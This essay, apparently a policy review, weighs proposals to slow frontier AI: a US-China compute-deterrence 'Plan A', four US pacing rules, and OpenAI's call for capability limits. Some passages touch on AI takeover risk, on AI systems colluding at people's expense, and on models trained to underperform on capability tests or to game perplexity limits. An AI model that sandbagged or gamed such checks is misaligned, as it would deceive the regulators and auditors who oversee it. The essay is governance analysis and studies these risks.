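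Plan A therefore makes it much harder for one laboratory's misaligned system to build its successor in private, but it also makes secret projects more dangerous. Its authors guess that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 14 percent if researchers had to live inside sealed data centres. They accept this risk because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects, and they think outside experts would catch regulators' mistakes.

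### If the deal breaks down

A slowdown that collapses could be worse than none. Chips would pile up while the slowdown kept companies from using them to build stronger systems, and if it collapsed, everyone could start using them at once. Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says the stockpile adds little risk in the eyes of someone who already thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the stockpile could make things much worse.

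Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would accept a similar vulnerability. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy its computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, describes the breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects, so the plan depends heavily on this threat.

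*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the threat comes with no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release, which American regulators consider dangerous. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban. According to the essay, a country would be unlikely to let its rival cripple its economy without first agreeing on rules for such cases. The essay also points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the signal that someone's AI research had become too dangerous might be a panel of experts who disagreed.

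Kokotajlo replied that even a deal with so little structure would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better one. Such a deal may be an improvement once it exists, but a government would still have the same reason to refuse to sign it.

The essay also questions whether China would want the deal. It puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. Kokotajlo conceded that a confident China would have less reason to sign, but said the United States would then have more, because the country that is falling behind gains most from agreeing to a tie. A deal would be hardest to reach if both countries expected to win.

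### Whether Plan A spreads power or concentrates it

Plan A would spread frontier AI among more companies and let governments monitor more closely how people use it. According to the essay, companies could use the equivalent of at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, out of as many as 100 billion, to run models without keeping any record. The plan also bans further advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid monitoring by running a strong model themselves. Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would control AI. He added that the plan would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban.

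A commenter objected more generally that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and they would have every reason to prefer that one. Rival AI systems could likewise make a deal at people's expense. The reply was that several governments sharing power is still much better than one dictator. That is true, but such an outcome falls short of the hopeful ending the plan describes.

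Séb Krier, who works at an AI laboratory, objected that the plan amounts to central planning and gives the state tools of repression. He also argued that companies would stop inventing algorithms if they had to give them away. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that governments can already see into data centres and take control of companies, so publishing the research would spread that power. It calls the weaker incentive to invent algorithms an advantage, because nobody can take back a dangerous algorithm once it is known.

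The two sides disagree partly because they expect different futures. If AI won't soon be able to do nearly all human work, Plan A accepts serious drawbacks to prevent something unlikely. Even readers who expect powerful AI complained that the response treated several of Krier's honest disagreements as misrepresentations. One author conceded that the plan would give governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to use the power badly.

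### Pacing American developers

A slowdown could begin outside China. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

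AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed the employees' statement in August with four proposals for American law:

| Proposal | What each company would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all its computing power to serve outside customers | Leaves none for safety research |
| Computing minimums | Use, for example, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes | Buys most of the extra time early, when it is less valuable |
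| Older models for research | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of existential catastrophe below a level that outside assessors check | Companies can put pressure on the assessors, and governments can abuse the system |

The nine-month rule would change the gaps between developers the most. A company could sell a new model months before it could use the model for its own research. By the time it could, its American rivals might be able to use the same model too. In the earlier example, rivals who shared all of the leader's speed-up faced a gap of 3 months of progress instead of 30. The rule would also delay when a misaligned system could shape its successor. But it wouldn't bind foreign developers, who could use American models for research as soon as the models went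 on sale.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best of the four proposals if a government can run it well. In its example, assessors expect a 75 percent chance of irreversible takeover at full speed, which regulation could cut to about 40 percent. With three leading companies, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month. If those risks were independent, the total would reach 40 percent after about 17 months. With six companies it would reach 64 percent in the same time, so a regulator would have to allow each company less risk as the number of companies grows.

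The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped development, because much of its progress comes from copying them. A domestic slowdown could therefore gain at most a year. It might not shorten the lead at all if America used the time to make its models harder to steal.

The think tank IFP accepts that automated AI research would be risky and that some preparation is worthwhile, but it objects that "pacing" could mean many different policies and that slowing down would also delay the benefits of better AI. The four proposals address the first objection better than the second.

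### OpenAI's limit and Kaplan's reply

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, so they want shared limits rather than a single project. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before each step up. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

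A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* words or word fragments that actually come next in a text, then

log perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Unlike the benchmarks that strong models have saturated, this measure can still register small improvements.

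In his December reply for Anthropic, Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses what models learn through reinforcement learning, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious. A company at the limit could train its model further to carry out long tasks without improving its text prediction. The model would become more capable, and perhaps more inclined to pursue goals of its own, while its official score stayed the same.

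Capability tests would catch more of this, but companies could deliberately train models to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect such training by training the models further on the tested skills and inspecting the company's research. A workable limit would probably need several measures and access to unreleased models.

Any fixed limit also lets rivals catch up while the leader waits, so one system is less likely to get far enough ahead to defeat the rest. But several companies would then be at the limit when it rose, and the race models mostly predict less caution in a close race.

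### Why a few developers can agree more easily

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the basic difficulty, which is that each laboratory may want to slow down only if the others do. Repeated dealings can help, because a company that cheats today loses the others' cooperation tomorrow. Suppose *n* equal companies share the benefits of a slowdown. A cheat takes the whole benefit for one period, then the others notice and the agreement ends, leaving nothing for anyone. If each company values the next period's benefit at δ times the present one's, keeping the agreement pays when

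δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

δ has to be at least 0.67 for three companies and at least 0.9 for ten, because each of the ten has a smaller share to lose by cheating. Faster detection helps by shortening the time in which a company can gain from cheating. But if a short burst of secret progress could give a company a decisive strategic advantage, that company wouldn't need anyone's cooperation afterwards, and even two companies might fail to agree. The AI Futures Project considers voluntary agreements very fragile, because any leading company could restart the race by leaving.

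An agreement among the three leaders would also leave out their followers. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, although followers might slow down without new American models to copy. A long pause would have to include the followers, and each new participant would make agreement harder.

Open-weight models add a problem that getting more parties to sign an agreement can't solve. OpenAI's *AI policy window* predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will get steadily closer to today's frontier. A regulator able to inspect a few large training projects still can't inspect everyone who has downloaded a model. Any limit on open models therefore has to apply before their weights are published.

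Competition law is an obstacle to both mergers and agreements. Forethought notes strong legal pressure against monopolies. American law also forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals not to sell better products could look like one, whatever its purpose. A government could remove much of this legal risk by imposing the limit itself, which would also bind trailing domestic developers that had refused to join an agreement.

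It would also reduce the number of parties that have to agree. Plan A can include dozens of frontier companies because the central bargain is between two governments, each of which is responsible for the companies on its own territory.
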